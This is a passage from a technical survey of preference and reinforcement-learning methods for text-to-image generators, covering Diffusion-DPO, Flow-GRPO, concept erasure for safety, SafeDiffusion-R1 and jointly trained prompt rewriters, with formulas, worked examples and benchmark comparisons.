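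Diffusion-DPO mixes known noise into the winner and the loser of a pair and measures four squared errors. Write $e^w_\theta$ and $e^l_\theta$ for the errors of the model in training on the winner and the loser, and $e^w_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $e^l_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for those of the frozen copy. The loss is the DPO loss with each log-probability replaced by minus an error, as Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum-DPO++*:

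$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(-\beta T\,\big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\mathrm{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

$T$ is the number of denoising steps. It appears because training picks one step at random to represent them all.

Suppose the frozen copy has an error of 0.10 on both images. After some training, the model's error is 0.08 on the winner and 0.11 on the loser, so the bracket equals −0.03. If $\beta T$ is 100, the model's implied probability that the winner is better has risen from 50% to 95%. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it also falls if the error rises on both images but rises more on the loser. A falling loss therefore does not prove that the pictures are improving.

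Diffusion-DPO takes its pairs in random order. Croitoru and colleagues start with easy pairs, whose images a reward model ranks far apart, and move on to closer ones. They also train more of the network as the pairs get harder, so that it does not overfit the easy ones early on. When no reward model is available, they generate one image from the full prompt and another with part of the encoded prompt hidden, and treat the first as the preferred image. On nine benchmarks covering faithfulness, looks and human preference, their method did better than plain Diffusion-DPO.

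Diffusion-DPO has had modest results. *CRAFT* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on about 851,000 examples raised the HPSv2.1 preference score of Stable Diffusion XL from 27.9 to 29.8. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-DPO raised the GenEval score only from 42.4% to 43.3%. One limitation is that the stored training pairs never change, so they cannot reflect the mistakes the model makes as it improves.

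### Learning from fresh images

GRPO avoids that limitation by scoring images the generator has just produced. But in a flow-matching model, the starting noise and the predicted velocities normally determine every later step. Although different starting noise still gives different images, each later step has only one possible outcome, so training can't raise or lower its probability.

Flow-GRPO, which Liu and colleagues credit as the first successful use of GRPO for image generation, makes each step random:

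$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + (v_\theta + b_t)\,\Delta t + \sigma_t \sqrt{\Delta t}\;\xi$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the predicted velocity, $\xi$ is fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The noise alone would change which pictures the model produces, so the correction $b_t$ pulls each picture back toward more probable ones. With the right correction, the random sampler produces the same distribution of pictures as the fixed one. The result of each step now follows a bell-shaped distribution around a computed average, so the formula for the probability of a denoising step applies again.

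Training then follows the GRPO recipe: a reward model scores a group of finished images for one prompt, and every step on an image's path gets that image's advantage, $A$. If $\rho$ is the ratio of a step's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that drew the image, the objective for that step is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

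This applies GRPO's usual limit on updates to each denoising step. The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets how far the ratio can move from 1 before the step stops contributing.

Giving every step the same credit is crude because early steps determine where the cats and the chair go, while late steps determine the fur. If an image scores low because the cats are on the wrong side, training also discourages the late steps, which may have been good. TreeGRPO starts several images from one partly finished picture, so differences in their scores must come from the later steps. Liu and colleagues report that this made training 2.4 times faster. DenseGRPO has the network predict the finished picture at each step and rewards the step for how much that prediction improved. It reached a PickScore of 23.1, compared with 22.5 for Flow-GRPO.

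Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score from 63% to 95% and text-rendering accuracy from 59% to 92%. These gains were far larger than Diffusion-DPO's on its older generator. But Flow-GRPO's training prompts resembled GenEval's, so part of the GenEval gain may come from training on similar short phrases.

DiffusionNFT, a later method, adds noise to finished images, as in ordinary training, and uses the images' rewards to move the network's predictions toward the good images and away from the bad ones. It never needs the probability of a sampling step, so it can generate the images with any sampler, including one that is not random.

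### Reward hacking and loss of variety

This kind of training depends on a good reward, and Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) show in *SafeDiffusion-R1* how badly it can go wrong with a poor one. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 1,500 prompts for nudity, using a reward that increased as the image matched the prompt less.

The training reduced nudity as intended, lowering the average score from a nudity detector from 0.99 to 0.018. But the model had learned to produce blurred pictures with no recognisable content, which also fail to match the prompt. FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of reference images (lower is better), rose from 91 to 167. The score for how well images matched their text fell from 27.1 to 23.3. With a better reward and 7,000 ordinary prompts added to the training, the detector's score fell further, to 0.002, while FID rose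 only to 99. So GRPO could remove the nudity without badly degrading the pictures, once blank pictures no longer received a good score.

Preference training can also narrow the range of pictures a model draws, even if each picture is good. The formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty shows how. Suppose a generator draws tabby cats half the time and cats of other colours otherwise, and the reward model scores tabbies higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the best model draws tabbies 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$, it draws them 98% of the time, so even this small preference means that a user who asks for four versions will usually get four tabbies.

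Average scores cannot reveal a loss of variety, since every picture scores at least as well as before. To detect it, a developer has to compare pictures generated from the same prompt. FID rises when variety falls, but it also rises with blur and odd colours, so a developer cannot tell from a rise alone which problem the model has.

### CRAFT: a hundred images

Preference training can use surprisingly few images. In CRAFT, Sun and colleagues began with 10,000 prompts and had a language model rewrite each one four times. The generator drew images from the originals and the rewrites, and three models (HPSv2.1, PickScore and a predictor of visual appeal) scored each image against the original prompt. They kept only groups in which a rewrite had produced a better image than the original on all three scores. That left 2,312 images, and they trained the generator on the best 100.

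Training uses the ordinary noise-prediction loss but multiplies each image's error by its advantage within its group. Sun and colleagues prove that, for small updates, lowering this loss raises a lower bound on the reward that GRPO-style training maximizes. The loss uses the original prompt, so the generator learns to draw from the user's plain words what it could previously draw only from a rewrite. This moves some of the benefit of a prompt rewriter into the generator's weights.

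On Stable Diffusion XL, this training took about 4 GPU-hours, compared with about 638 for Diffusion-DPO. The 4 hours exclude generating and scoring roughly 50,000 candidate images. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 27.9 to 32.7, but CRAFT had also used that score to help select the training images. ImageReward is better evidence because it played no part in the selection. It rose from 0.82 to 1.31, compared with 1.04 for Diffusion-DPO. The training mostly made the generator's pictures more attractive, and GenEval improved much less. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, CRAFT raised the GenEval score from 42.4% to 45.8%, and the position score only from 3.5% to 6.8%.

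Careful selection of training images seems to matter less than one would expect from the headline score. In a separate comparison, training on the top 100 images gave an HPSv2.1 score of 33.2, 500 images picked at random from the 2,312 gave 33.1, and the full set gave 32.2. The full set's lower score could come from overtraining, since that run lasted 1,000 steps and the top-100 run lasted 200. The choice of scorer made a larger difference. Choosing images by PickScore alone even gave a higher HPSv2.1 score (31.7) than choosing them by HPSv2.1 alone (30.3).

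### Erasing a concept

Preference training makes some pictures more likely than others. An operator that bans certain pictures needs them to be very unlikely for any prompt, including prompts written to get around the ban. Concept erasure is the usual safety training for this.

#### Training away from the concept

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, is one of the early methods and still a common baseline. It needs a frozen copy of the generator and a name for the concept, such as "nudity". At each training step, the frozen copy predicts the noise in a partly noisy picture twice, once with the concept as the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The target for the model in training is

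$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t \mid c) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \varnothing) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \varnothing)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the frozen weights, $\theta^*$ the weights in training, $c$ the concept and $\varnothing$ the empty prompt. The loss is the squared difference between the two sides. The target is classifier-free guidance with a negative strength, $w = -\eta$. If one value of the predicted noise is 0.5 for "nudity" and 0.2 for the empty prompt, then with $\eta = 1$ the target for that value is −0.1. At every step, the trained model steers away from the concept as a negative prompt would, but a user who runs the model cannot simply leave this steering out.

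The result depends on which layers the developer trains. Kumar and colleagues report that unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated images with 646 exposed body parts on I2P, a standard set of 4,703 prompts. ESD cut this to 312 when it trained only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network, and to 121 when it trained other layers.

Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *EraseFlow*, criticize ESD for treating all denoising steps alike, although early steps are far more open-ended than late ones. Their method works with whole denoising paths. The generator draws a picture from a safe prompt, such as "fully dressed", and training makes that entire path probable when the prompt is "nudity", so the unsafe prompt leads to pictures like those from the safe one. They prove that if the loss reaches exactly zero, the two prompts give identical distributions of images, though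 real training only approaches this.

#### Solving for the new weights

Some edits need no training loop at all. In the cross-attention layers, a matrix $W$ multiplies the vector for each word before the result goes to the picture. A closed-form edit looks for a new matrix $W'$ that treats each word to be erased, $c_i$, as if it were a harmless replacement, $c_i^*$, and leaves a list of other words, $c_j$, alone:

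$$\min_{W'} \; \sum_i \|W' c_i - W c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_j \|W' c_j - W c_j\|^2$$

This is a least-squares problem, so the answer comes from a formula:

$$W' = W\Big(\sum_i c_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_j c_j c_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_i c_i^\top + \sum_j c_j c_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

For example, a developer could erase Van Gogh's style by mapping "Van Gogh" to "painting" and putting "Monet" among the words to keep. UCE, a well-known method of this type, took 5 seconds in Kusumba and colleagues' tests, while ESD took 45 minutes.

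UCE edits the model with a formula built from a list of words, and it protects best against those words. It cut the share of I2P prompts that produced nudity from 94% to 20%, close to ESD's 13%. But when an attack program searched for prompts that would get past the edits, 87% of its attempts succeeded against UCE and 79% against ESD. Only 34% succeeded against EraseFlow, and 17% against AdvUnlearn, which trains against such attacks. Combining AdvUnlearn with EraseFlow reduced the rate to 1.4%.

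#### Training the text encoder alone

Another option is to change only the text encoder, which turns the prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings, and leave the part that draws the image untouched. The rest of the generator receives the prompt only as embeddings, so if the embedding of an unsafe prompt no longer carries the unsafe part, the generator cannot draw it.

Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, train the encoder on 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts. With $\tau$ for the original encoder, $\tau_s$ for the new one, and $p_s$ and $p_u$ for a safe and an unsafe prompt, the loss for the pair is

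$$\|\tau_s(p_s) - \tau(p_s)\| + \lambda\,\big|\cos\!\big(\tau_s(p_u),\, \tau(p_u)\big)\big|$$

The first term keeps the embeddings of safe prompts where they were, and the second rotates those of unsafe prompts until they are at right angles to their old direction. Hu and colleagues chose to change the direction because, in an experiment on the original encoder, rotating an unsafe embedding by a fixed distance removed 99.3% of the exposed body parts, while lengthening it by the same distance removed only 35.7%.

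On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeText removed at least 98.4% of exposed body parts on every test set, including three sets of adversarial prompts. On five other generators, including Stable Diffusion XL, it removed at least 90%. It also changed images from safe prompts much less than ESD did, with an average perceptual difference from the original model's image of about 0.21, against about 0.51 for ESD. A larger difference does not necessarily mean a worse image, since a different picture can be just as good. For an unsafe prompt, the loss specifies only a direction to avoid, so nothing ensures that the safe picture will match the rest of the request.

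Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) supply that direction in *TEA*. They had a language model write 50 explicit prompts and five harmless counterparts for each. For "a topless woman in garden", one counterpart is "a woman in summer dress in garden". They then trained a small network, the discriminator, to tell from the embeddings which prompts were explicit, while training the encoder to make the discriminator fail. A second loss keeps the embeddings of the harmless prompts close to their original values.

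The aim has a simple justification. Let $R_c$ be the chance that an explicit prompt produces nudity, and $R_a$ the chance that a harmless one does. Farashah and colleagues show that

$$R_c \le R_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d$$

where $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is the largest gap that any classifier in a broad class can find between the embeddings of the two kinds of prompt. Suppose the best classifier flags 54% of explicit prompts and 50% of harmless ones, and harmless prompts produce nudity 1% of the time. Explicit prompts can then produce it at most 5% of the time. The frozen generator cannot act on a difference that is no longer there. But the bound covers only the kind of explicit prompt for which the gap is small, and an attacker will look for other kinds, so TEA still has to prove itself against attacks.

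Training with TEA took 5 seconds and cut the average success rate of three sets of adversarial prompts against Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 92.6% to 1.1%. Farashah and colleagues also erased ten celebrities at once. A face recogniser then identified those ten with less than 1% accuracy, but its accuracy on 100 celebrities they had meant to keep also fell, from 89.8% to 82.6%. They leave open whether later fine-tuning can restore what TEA removes.

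### SafeDiffusion-R1 in full

Kumar and colleagues use GRPO for safety training. A normal reward for matching the prompt would encourage the generator to obey unsafe prompts, while penalising the match leads to blurred pictures. They therefore shift the prompt slightly toward safety before measuring how well the picture matches it.

#### The steered reward

The reward builds on HPSv2, the preference model that also appeared as a target for sampling-time steering. Like CLIP, it places texts and images in one space, as vectors of length 1, where similar things lie close together. Kumar and colleagues embed a few safe descriptions, such as "appropriate image", and a few unsafe ones. They subtract the average unsafe vector from the average safe one and scale the result to length 1. This gives a safety direction:

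$$v = \frac{\bar z_{\text{safe}} - \bar z_{\text{unsafe}}}{\|\bar z_{\text{safe}} - \bar z_{\text{unsafe}}\|}$$

For a prompt with embedding $z_T$, the product $z_T \cdot v$ tells whether it leans toward safety or away from it. If the product is zero or positive, the reward is the ordinary match between image and prompt, $z_I \cdot z_T$. If it is negative, the reward uses a steered prompt instead:

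$$r = z_I \cdot z_T', \qquad z_T' = \frac{z_T + \alpha v}{\|z_T + \alpha v\|}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the first coordinate measure safety, so that $v = (1, 0)$, and let the second represent everything else in the scene. An explicit prompt sits at $(-0.6,\ 0.8)$. Adding $0.5v$ gives $(-0.1,\ 0.8)$, or about $(-0.12,\ 0.99)$ after scaling to unit length.

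| Image | Position | Match with the prompt | Match with the steered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit picture of the scene | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Same scene with clothes on | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Wholesome but unrelated picture | (1, 0) | −0.60 | −0.12 |

With the original prompt, the explicit picture gets the highest reward. After steering, the clothed version of the same scene does, and the unrelated picture still gets little. In this example, if the steering strength $\alpha$ were above 1.4, the unrelated picture would get a higher reward than the clothed scene, and the generator would learn to ignore the request.

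Steering changes only the reward. The generator still receives the user's original prompt during and after training, so it learns to produce a safe image from an unsafe prompt without a rewriter.

#### Training

The training prompts were about 1,900 descriptions of nudity, written by the language model Grok, and more than 7,100 ordinary prompts in the style of GenEval. For each prompt, the generator produced 16 images from the same starting noise, so the differences between them came from the random steps. Training covered the last 40 of the 50 denoising steps. It used a KL penalty and allowed each step's probability to change by only 0.01% before clipping. Kumar and colleagues trained a LoRA with about 2.4 million weights, less than 0.3% of the network.

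The results were sensitive to the choice of descriptions used for the safety direction. When Kumar and colleagues used a larger and more varied set written by ChatGPT, the GenEval score fell to 10.8%. More varied unsafe prompts did not cause such a drop. A version trained on over 30,000 safety prompts, covering subjects such as harassment and shocking content, scored 48.8%.

#### Results

On I2P, one version of the model reduced the share of images that a classifier labeled inappropriate from 48.9% to 18.07%, and detections of exposed body parts from 646 to 31. Another version, which used only unsafe descriptions to define its reward, reduced the share to 33.43% and the detections to 15.

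The difference between 31 and 15 detections matters less than it seems, because the detector also counts feet, bellies and armpits. Without those, the original model had 304 detections, the version with 31 had four, and the version with 15 had three. The version with both safe and unsafe descriptions is therefore better, because it removes almost as much nudity and far more of everything else.

That version also improved on topics that its unsafe training prompts did not cover. The share of inappropriate images fell from 46% to 17% on prompts about violence and from 48% to 16% on prompts about self-harm, but only from 40% to 26% on prompts about illegal activity. The safe descriptions probably explain some of this improvement, because a phrase like "appropriate image" applies to much more than clothing, and the version without safe descriptions improved much less.

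GenEval rose from 42.08% to 47.83%. Since most of the training prompts resembled GenEval's, this shows that a single run can teach both composition and safety, not that safety training improves composition. Almost two thirds of the gain came from prompts with two objects, while counting fell from 31.6% to 30.0%. Training on the nudity prompts alone brought GenEval to 44.12%, so it at least didn't lower the score. But on everyday captions, FID worsened from 37.4 to 52.3. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on generated images, which moved the model away from the photographs that FID uses for comparison.

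#### Newer generators

All these results use Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022, as the base model. Researchers keep using it so they can easily compare their results with those of earlier methods, but results on it are weak evidence of how well a method works on a modern generator. Its text encoder is small, and it passes only 3% of GenEval's position prompts before any safety training.

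TEA was tested on newer models too. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a 2024 flow-matching model with a much larger text encoder, it cut the average success rate of adversarial prompts from 42.8% to 7.5%, while the best rival method in the test reduced it to 24.9%. The trained encoders also lowered the success rate on FLUX.1-dev without further training. Erasure therefore works on the newer design, but less completely than on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the success rate fell to 1.1%.

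### Does safety training cost quality?

Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond the Safety Tax* that removing an unsafe concept such as nudity from a generator also damages harmless concepts, such as bedrooms, that rely on the same internal features. They call the resulting loss of quality the safety tax, whether it comes from editing the weights or from steering the model during generation.

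Their own measurements give the argument mixed support. On everyday captions, ESD lowered the match between text and image from 31.3 to 30.4, but FID improved slightly, from 25.2 to 24.6. SafeGen, which also changes the weights, lowered the match slightly less, to 30.6, but worsened FID to 30.0. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the denoising steps without any training, had the largest losses. At its strongest setting, the match fell to 29.1 and FID rose to 36.5, so these losses, where they occur, are not specific to training.

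Kusumba and colleagues tested more methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 10,000 everyday captions for quality and the prompt-searching attack for safety:

| Method | Attacks that succeed | Text match (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 26.4 | 18.9 |
| UCE | 87% | 25.6 | 18.4 |
| ESD | 79% | 25.9 | 18.8 |
| RACE | 51% | 25.2 | 21.4 |
| EraseFlow | 34% | 25.7 | 17.9 |
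| AdvUnlearn | 17% | 24.8 | 21.6 |

Every method in the table makes images match the text less well, by 2% to 6%. Only RACE and AdvUnlearn, which train against attacks, also make FID worse. EraseFlow is the main reason to think that resisting attacks doesn't have to reduce quality this way, since it resists attacks better than RACE and keeps more quality. But adding AdvUnlearn to EraseFlow nearly eliminated successful attacks and brought back the loss of quality.

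The figures cannot be pooled across studies, and only comparisons within one study mean much. The same unprotected generator has an FID of 18.9 in Kusumba and colleagues' tests, 25.2 in Meng and colleagues' and 37.4 in Kumar and colleagues'. The measured share of unsafe images on I2P also varies, from 27% in Meng and colleagues' tests to 48.9% in Kumar and colleagues'.

Everyday captions can also miss damage because few of them mention anything close to an erased concept. An average over thousands of street scenes and dinner plates can hide serious damage to swimwear, medical drawings or classical sculpture. Tests closer to the concept do reveal damage, as with TEA's loss of other celebrities. Kusumba and colleagues tried to remove small details, such as the wings of a Pegasus, while keeping the rest of the picture. Among the methods that do not train against attacks, ESD was the best at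 removing the detail, scoring 94 out of 100. It scored only 59 on a measure that also counted what the picture should have kept, compared with 76 for EraseFlow. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, RECE, a closed-form method, lowered the share of correct pictures on GenEval's two-object prompts from 40% to 27%, although those prompts have nothing to do with nudity.

A slightly worse match between image and prompt therefore seems normal, and larger losses are likely for concepts close to the erased one or when the developer requires resistance to attacks. Extra training on ordinary prompts can recover some of the loss, as SafeDiffusion-R1's GenEval score shows, but its FID suggests that the recovery is partial.

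Meng and colleagues train a separate module and leave the generator unchanged. The module, SafePatch, starts as a copy of half of the denoising network and adds a correction to each noise prediction. It trains on unsafe prompts paired with safe versions of the same scene, and on harmless prompts that need no correction. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it cut unsafe images from 27% to 7% with no loss on everyday captions. On Stable Diffusion XL, it cut them from 12.4% to 0.8%, and the score for matching the text fell only from 34.6 to 34.4. SafePatch adds computation for every image. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, train a much smaller controller that tracks the image as it forms and sets, at intervals, how strongly to steer it away from unsafe content.

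## Rewriting and training tested side by side

Most of the experiments so far changed either the prompt or the weights, but not both. A developer with access to both could combine rewriting with training, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues found in *PromptRL* (2026) that the two can work against each other, even though a clearer prompt should help a better generator too.

### A rewriter can make a trained generator worse

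Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model with no special training in rewriting, paraphrased GenEval's prompts. The paraphrases raised the score of Stable Diffusion 3, which was not trained with reinforcement learning, from 0.58 to 0.63. But they lowered the Flow-GRPO model's score from 0.92 to 0.81 and the DiffusionNFT model's from 0.88 to 0.77. Text-rendering accuracy fell less, from 0.89 to 0.86 for both trained models. On the paraphrased prompts, both trained models still beat Stable Diffusion 3 on GenEval, but their lead was about half as large.

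Wang and colleagues conclude that the trained generators had adapted to the wording of their training prompts. Flow-GRPO's training prompts come from templates like GenEval's, so requests for two objects all have nearly the same short form. Training improves the generator's response to prompts of that form, but the reward doesn't test whether the improvement carries over to longer descriptions of the same scene.

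*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) narrows down what such a model could have fitted. None of GenEval's 553 prompts is among Flow-GRPO's 33,199 distinct training prompts, so the model cannot have memorised the test. Zhang and Liu also trained their own generator on prompts about position. It got 53% of images right both on its training prompts and on new prompts about the same objects, but only about 40% on prompts about objects that never appeared in training. The choice of training objects therefore mattered more than whether the model had seen the exact prompt. However, all these test prompts followed the usual template, so the model could still have fitted the template's style.

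The rewriter itself may also lower the scores. Suppose it spoils 12% of the prompts, perhaps by dropping a count or adding an object, and has no other effect. Even without overfitting, a score of 0.92 would then fall to 0.81 and a score of 0.88 to 0.77, matching the scores Wang and colleagues measured. A weaker generator has fewer correct images to lose and more to gain from added detail, so its score could still rise. Some evidence supports this explanation. Huang and colleagues found that small language models made images worse when they rewrote prompts without being trained to. Untrained Qwen2.5-VL also lowered the score of the image-editing model FLUX.1-Kontext from 1.19 to 1.01 before Wang and colleagues had trained FLUX.1-Kontext.

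A test without a rewriter gives better evidence for overfitting. Wang and colleagues trained one generator entirely on rewritten prompts, then tested it on GenEval's original ones. It scored 0.83, against 0.94 for a generator that had also trained on some original prompts. Because the test prompts weren't rewritten, faulty paraphrasing of them can't explain the gap, so the wording used in training probably matters.

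Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. In *PE-OPSD*, Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026) added a rewriter to Z-Image-Turbo, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Its GenEval score rose from 0.74 to 0.85 when the rewriter was GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model than Qwen2.5-VL, but only to 0.75 with a 7-billion-parameter rewriter. Developers can also take the precaution of training on more varied prompts. *Lens* (2026) describes a generator whose developers used 8,406 prompts covering many kinds of request to keep it from overfitting to a few.

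### Training the rewriter and the generator together

PromptRL addresses this problem by training both models at once, so that each adapts to the other. Joint training also addresses a lack of variety. GRPO learns only from differences within a group of images, and newer generators tend to produce nearly the same image each time. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, images made from one prompt scored 0.58 to 0.72 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.92 to 0.93 with FLUX.1-dev. Rewording the prompt lowered FLUX.1-dev's score to about 0.85. Reinforcement learning can reduce variety further. Zhang and Liu found that Flow-GRPO training reduced the variety among images of the same prompt by a third.

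For each training prompt, PromptRL makes a group of eight images. Two use the original prompt, and for each of the other six, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL writes a new prompt. FLUX.1-dev draws every image from different starting noise, and a reward model scores the results. Each image then gets an advantage $A_i$ relative to the whole group, as in ordinary GRPO. The updates for the two models follow

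$$\nabla J_\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log G_\theta(x_i \mid p_i), \qquad \nabla J_\phi = \sum_{i=3}^{8} A_i \,\nabla_\phi \log \rho_\phi(p_i \mid p)$$

Here $p_i$ is the prompt used for image $x_i$, and images 1 and 2 use the original prompt $p$. As before, $\rho_\phi(p_i \mid p)$ is the probability that the rewriter turns $p$ into $p_i$. The generator learns from all eight images, and the rewriter learns only from the six whose prompts it wrote. The models share the image reward, but no gradient passes between them, so training doesn't have to compute how a change of wording would alter each pixel. The rewriter also gets an equally weighted reward for answering in the required format.

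For the prompt about the cats and the chair, suppose the two images from the original prompt score 1 and 0, and the six from rewrites score 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0. The average is 1.5, so training encourages the four rewrites that scored 2 or 3. It discourages the rewrite that scored 1, although that rewrite did as well as the better image from the original prompt.

Keeping two original prompts in each group turned out to be important. Wang and colleagues varied the number and tested each generator on GenEval's original prompts with no rewriter:

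| Original prompts per group of eight | Position | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

They explain the poor result with one original prompt by saying that the rewriter soon finds better wording, so the image from the original nearly always scores below average. Training then pushes the generator away from what it drew for the original prompt without showing it anything better. They argue that two originals compete with each other. This explanation seems incomplete, because both originals can still score below the group's average, as they do in the cat example.

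The finished system, with its rewriter, scored 0.97 on GenEval and 0.98 on text rendering. It needed about half as many rollouts to reach the level where training the generator alone had stopped improving. The whole GenEval run took 200,000 rollouts on eight H100 GPUs. Wang and colleagues also trained one system for composition, text rendering and PickScore together, assigning each training prompt to one of the three scorers. That system did slightly worse on each, scoring 0.93 on GenEval and 0.96 on text rendering.

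For image editing, training with 60,000 rollouts raised FLUX.1-Kontext's score on EditReward, a reward model for edits, from 1.19 to 1.43. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 1.37. The trained editor scored 1.36 without the rewriter, so most of the gain came from changes to the editor's weights. The rewriter helped most with removing objects, where it raised the score from 0.98 to 1.24. The rewriter receives the image as input, so it can turn a vague instruction into one that specifies what to remove and what to keep. EditReward was also the training reward, so these scores may overstate how much better the edits look to people.

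Joint training makes the generator dependent on its rewriter. When Wang and colleagues replaced the trained rewriter with a different language model, Qwen3, the GenEval score fell from 0.97 to 0.88, which is worse than using no rewriter. They accept this as a consequence of designing the two as one system, but an operator who wants to update the rewriter may have to train the generator again. The trained rewriter is easier to reuse. It raised Stable Diffusion 3's score from 0.58 to 0.77 without further training.

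### Rewriting alone, training alone and both

The table collects GenEval scores for each approach.

| What developers trained | Generator | Training prompts | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter (POET) | FLUX.1-dev | About 60,000, with a vision-language model as judge | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Generator, with twice PromptRL's rollouts | FLUX.1-dev | 50,000 in GenEval's style | 0.66 | 0.93 |
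| Both (PromptRL), tested without the rewriter | FLUX.1-dev | The same 50,000 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Both (PromptRL), tested with the rewriter | FLUX.1-dev | The same 50,000 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Nothing; untrained rewriter added | Stable Diffusion 3 | None | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Rewriter, for this generator | Stable Diffusion 3 | Not stated | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Generator (Flow-GRPO) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 50,000 in GenEval's style | 0.63 | 0.92 |

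The three FLUX.1-dev rows can be compared because they use the same training prompts. Training the generator alone achieves nearly all of the improvement. On GenEval, the jointly trained generator scores only one point higher without its rewriter, though joint training used half the rollouts, and using the rewriter adds three points. Differences this small mean little on GenEval. Text rendering gives better evidence for joint training, because the jointly trained generator reached 0.97 without its rewriter, compared with 0.93 for the generator trained alone.

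POET's row can't be compared with the other FLUX.1-dev rows. Chen and colleagues measured their own baseline, while Wang and colleagues took the 0.66 from another paper. More importantly, POET's reward covered general faithfulness and image quality, while the other runs trained directly on GenEval's checks, with prompts like GenEval's. RePrompt, at 0.76, can't replace POET in the comparison because its developers also used a different training setup.

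PromptRL includes no run that trains only the rewriter on FLUX.1-dev, which would be the fairest test of rewriting alone. The closest substitute is the rewriter trained for Stable Diffusion 3, presumably on GenEval's own score. It gained 25 points, far more than POET did on any generator. Flow-GRPO reached a higher score, but it started from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and its baseline in the table comes from a different test. Training the generator still looks stronger on GenEval, but by much less than the gap between POET and PromptRL.

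Training seems to help most with positioning objects. Zhang and Liu tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after Flow-GRPO, counting an image as correct only if it had the exact number of each object. Before training, 16% of images for the position prompts were correct, and 69% of those prompts produced at least one correct image in 32 tries. After training, 94% of images were correct. The best of 128 images from the original model was correct for only 89% of the prompts. For GenEval's other five skills, keeping the best of eight images from the original model achieved 90% of the improvement that training did.

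Zhang and Liu did not try rewording the prompts. POET also helped FLUX.1-dev most on position, so better wording might recover part of this gain. The untrained model got "a cup left of an umbrella" wrong in all 32 tries. On the prompts it never solved, it usually left out at least one object, and when it drew both, it arranged them correctly only 5% of the time. This looks more like a layout bias than an inability to draw cups or umbrellas.

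Some errors may be easier to fix by rewriting the prompt than by training the model. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium draws "a purple bear" as a toy, which GenEval's detector counts as a teddy bear and marks wrong. Training with Flow-GRPO did not change this. A version trained without the KL penalty drew a purple animal, but it also gave every image the same pale background. A rewriter could change the prompt to specify a live bear with purple fur, though nobody seems to have tested this.

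### Comparing the two on safety

GenEval tests whether images follow prompts and contains no requests for banned content, so these scores don't show which approach better enforces an operator's rules.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PromptGuard*, did test safety rewriting and safety training on the same generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used POSI as the rewriter and compared it with two ways of changing the weights, UCE and SafeGen. A classifier measured the share of unsafe images:

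| Method | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts | Average of four categories | Text match on harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.2% | 30.0% | 39.2% | 26.5 |
| POSI | 45.2% | 18.5% | 27.9% | 25.0 |
| SafeGen | 2.2% | 30.8% | 23.9% | 26.6 |
| UCE | 1.8% | 8.2% | 12.5% | 25.4 |

UCE was safer than the rewriter POSI in every category and did slightly less harm to ordinary requests. SafeGen did much better than POSI on sexual content but had no effect on violence, which POSI reduced. A second safety classifier ranked the methods in the same order on average. These results are weak evidence against rewriting in general, because POSI is an early system and SPOT leaves far more harmless captions unchanged. *Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) also uses POSI as its example of a safety rewriter, so newer rewriters have rarely been compared directly with safety training.

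PromptGuard, Yuan and colleagues' own method, produced the lowest share of unsafe images in the test, 5.8%. It attaches a learned set of numbers to every encoded prompt and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. It is therefore a form of prompt-level alignment, although the numbers it adds can't be read as text.

No study seems to have compared the two approaches on a recent generator with the same prompts. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, tested a rewriter on Stable Diffusion 3.5. When a small Llama model rewrote prompts written to evade safeguards, the share of safe images rose from 72.2% to 94.7%. They did not test a safety-trained version of that generator. Farashah and colleagues tested TEA on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but they used different attacks, so their results cannot provide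 the missing comparison.

### Training a rewriter's effect into the weights

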